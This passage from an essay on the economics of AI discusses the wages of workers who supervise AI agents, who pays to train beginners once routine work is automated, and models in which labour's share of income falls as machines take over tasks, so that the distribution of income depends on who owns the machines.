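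A supervisor who gets through 3.7 times as many batches won't automatically earn 3.7 times as much. The firm only has to pay her enough to keep her from leaving, and the rest of the gain goes to its clients or owners. Her best argument for a raise is that she catches errors other people miss, but the firm can't know whether she does unless it plants errors in the batches she checks.

The status of people who manage agents is also uncertain. Someone in charge of 11 agents can't promote them, learn from them or count on any of them to defend her, as she could with people, and she may take the blame when one of them pays a fraudster. If a company makes her accountable for a million dollars of payments a month, it could reasonably pay her like other employees with that much responsibility.

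### Who trains the next supervisors

Beginners have traditionally paid for part of their training by doing routine work. A trainee might cost $40,000 a year and do work worth $35,000. Her employer would lose $5,000 a year, or $15,000 over three years, and gain an experienced clerk. If an agent could do the same work for $10,000 a year, her work would be worth only that much to the employer, and training her would cost $90,000 over the three years.

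A rival could let another firm spend the $90,000 and then offer her a slightly higher salary. Lambert and Schindler cite a 2014 experiment by Amanda Pallais in which hiring an inexperienced worker showed every other employer how good that worker was, so the firm that took the risk didn't get the full benefit. Firms therefore hire too few beginners even without AI, and AI could make the shortage worse.

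Some firms may instead give beginners harder work. Rost and Stephany describe research by Westby and colleagues, who found that the junior software jobs that remained after ChatGPT's release required more experience, problem-solving and communication. That helps the few who already have these skills, but beginners without experience can't get these jobs to gain it.

If remote work is partly to blame, part of the remedy may be inexpensive. In a study that Lambert and Schindler cite, working in the office one day a month made workers more productive than working fully remotely, and they also talked to their managers more. The University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring* suggests that employers redesign hybrid work around training and mentoring.

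If AI has taken over the routine work, trainees' practice no longer brings in enough money to cover its cost, and someone has to pay for it. Trainees could accept lower wages, though poorer ones couldn't afford to. Governments could subsidise training, or an industry could charge every firm a levy and give the money to those that train people, so that firms no longer gained by poaching trained workers instead of training their own.

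### If machines can do every task

The bookkeeping example left four tasks for people. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, 2024) examines what happens to wages as that number falls towards zero. In their model, machines take over increasingly complex tasks while companies build more machines.

Wages in the model depend on how fast automation advances relative to the supply of machines. Suppose an economy needs ten tasks done and machines can do nine. If machines are plentiful, the tenth task limits output, so the people who do it are scarce and can earn a great deal. If automation outpaces the supply of machines, too many displaced workers compete for the remaining tasks, and wages can fall long before machines can do everything. Once machines can also do the tenth task, human labour is no longer scarce and wages collapse.

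Long-run wages depend mostly on whether there is a limit to how complex human work can get, which nobody can check yet. Wages may rise forever if there are always more complex tasks, and enough of them, but not if there is a limit and machines reach it. Rising wages today would fit both cases, because people can do well until machines can do the last task.

In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), Restrepo assumes that machines can do all valuable work and that computing power keeps growing. In his model, machines eventually do all the work that economic growth requires, and people may keep some of the rest. A worker's wage then approaches the value of the computing power needed to replace her. For example, if a computer could do a $50-an-hour job for $5 an hour, the wage for that job would fall toward $5.

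In this economy, output grows in proportion to computing power *C* plus the work people do, *L*, measured by the computing power that could replace it. Labour's share of income is therefore:

*L* ÷ (*C* + *L*)

If *C* and *L* are equal, workers get half. If computing power grows to 99 times *L*, they get 1 per cent, even if nobody has taken a pay cut. The title refers to the idea that the economy would barely shrink if people then stopped working.

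Both models simplify a great deal. Customers may go on paying for a human nurse or musician even when a machine is as good, which would keep some wages up. But machines and people would compete for scarce land and energy, so a wage might buy less food. The models are also more definite about where an economy ends up than about how long it takes to get there.

When work earns only a tiny share of total income, who is rich depends on who owns the machines. For example, a country of 100 people might produce 100 units of income a year, 60 of them from work. Machines might then raise production to 3,000 units while work still earns 60 in total. If everyone owns an equal share of the machines, each person gets 30 units a year, 30 times the old average. If ten people own them all, each owner gets about 295 units and the other 90 people get 0.6 each, the same as they used to earn from work.

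Better training wouldn't help the 90 much, since they would still compete with machines that can do the same work. They would need a share of the income from the machines, through savings, a public investment fund or taxes on the owners. Most people could more easily buy shares while they still earned a good wage, and get the taxes passed while governments still needed their work.
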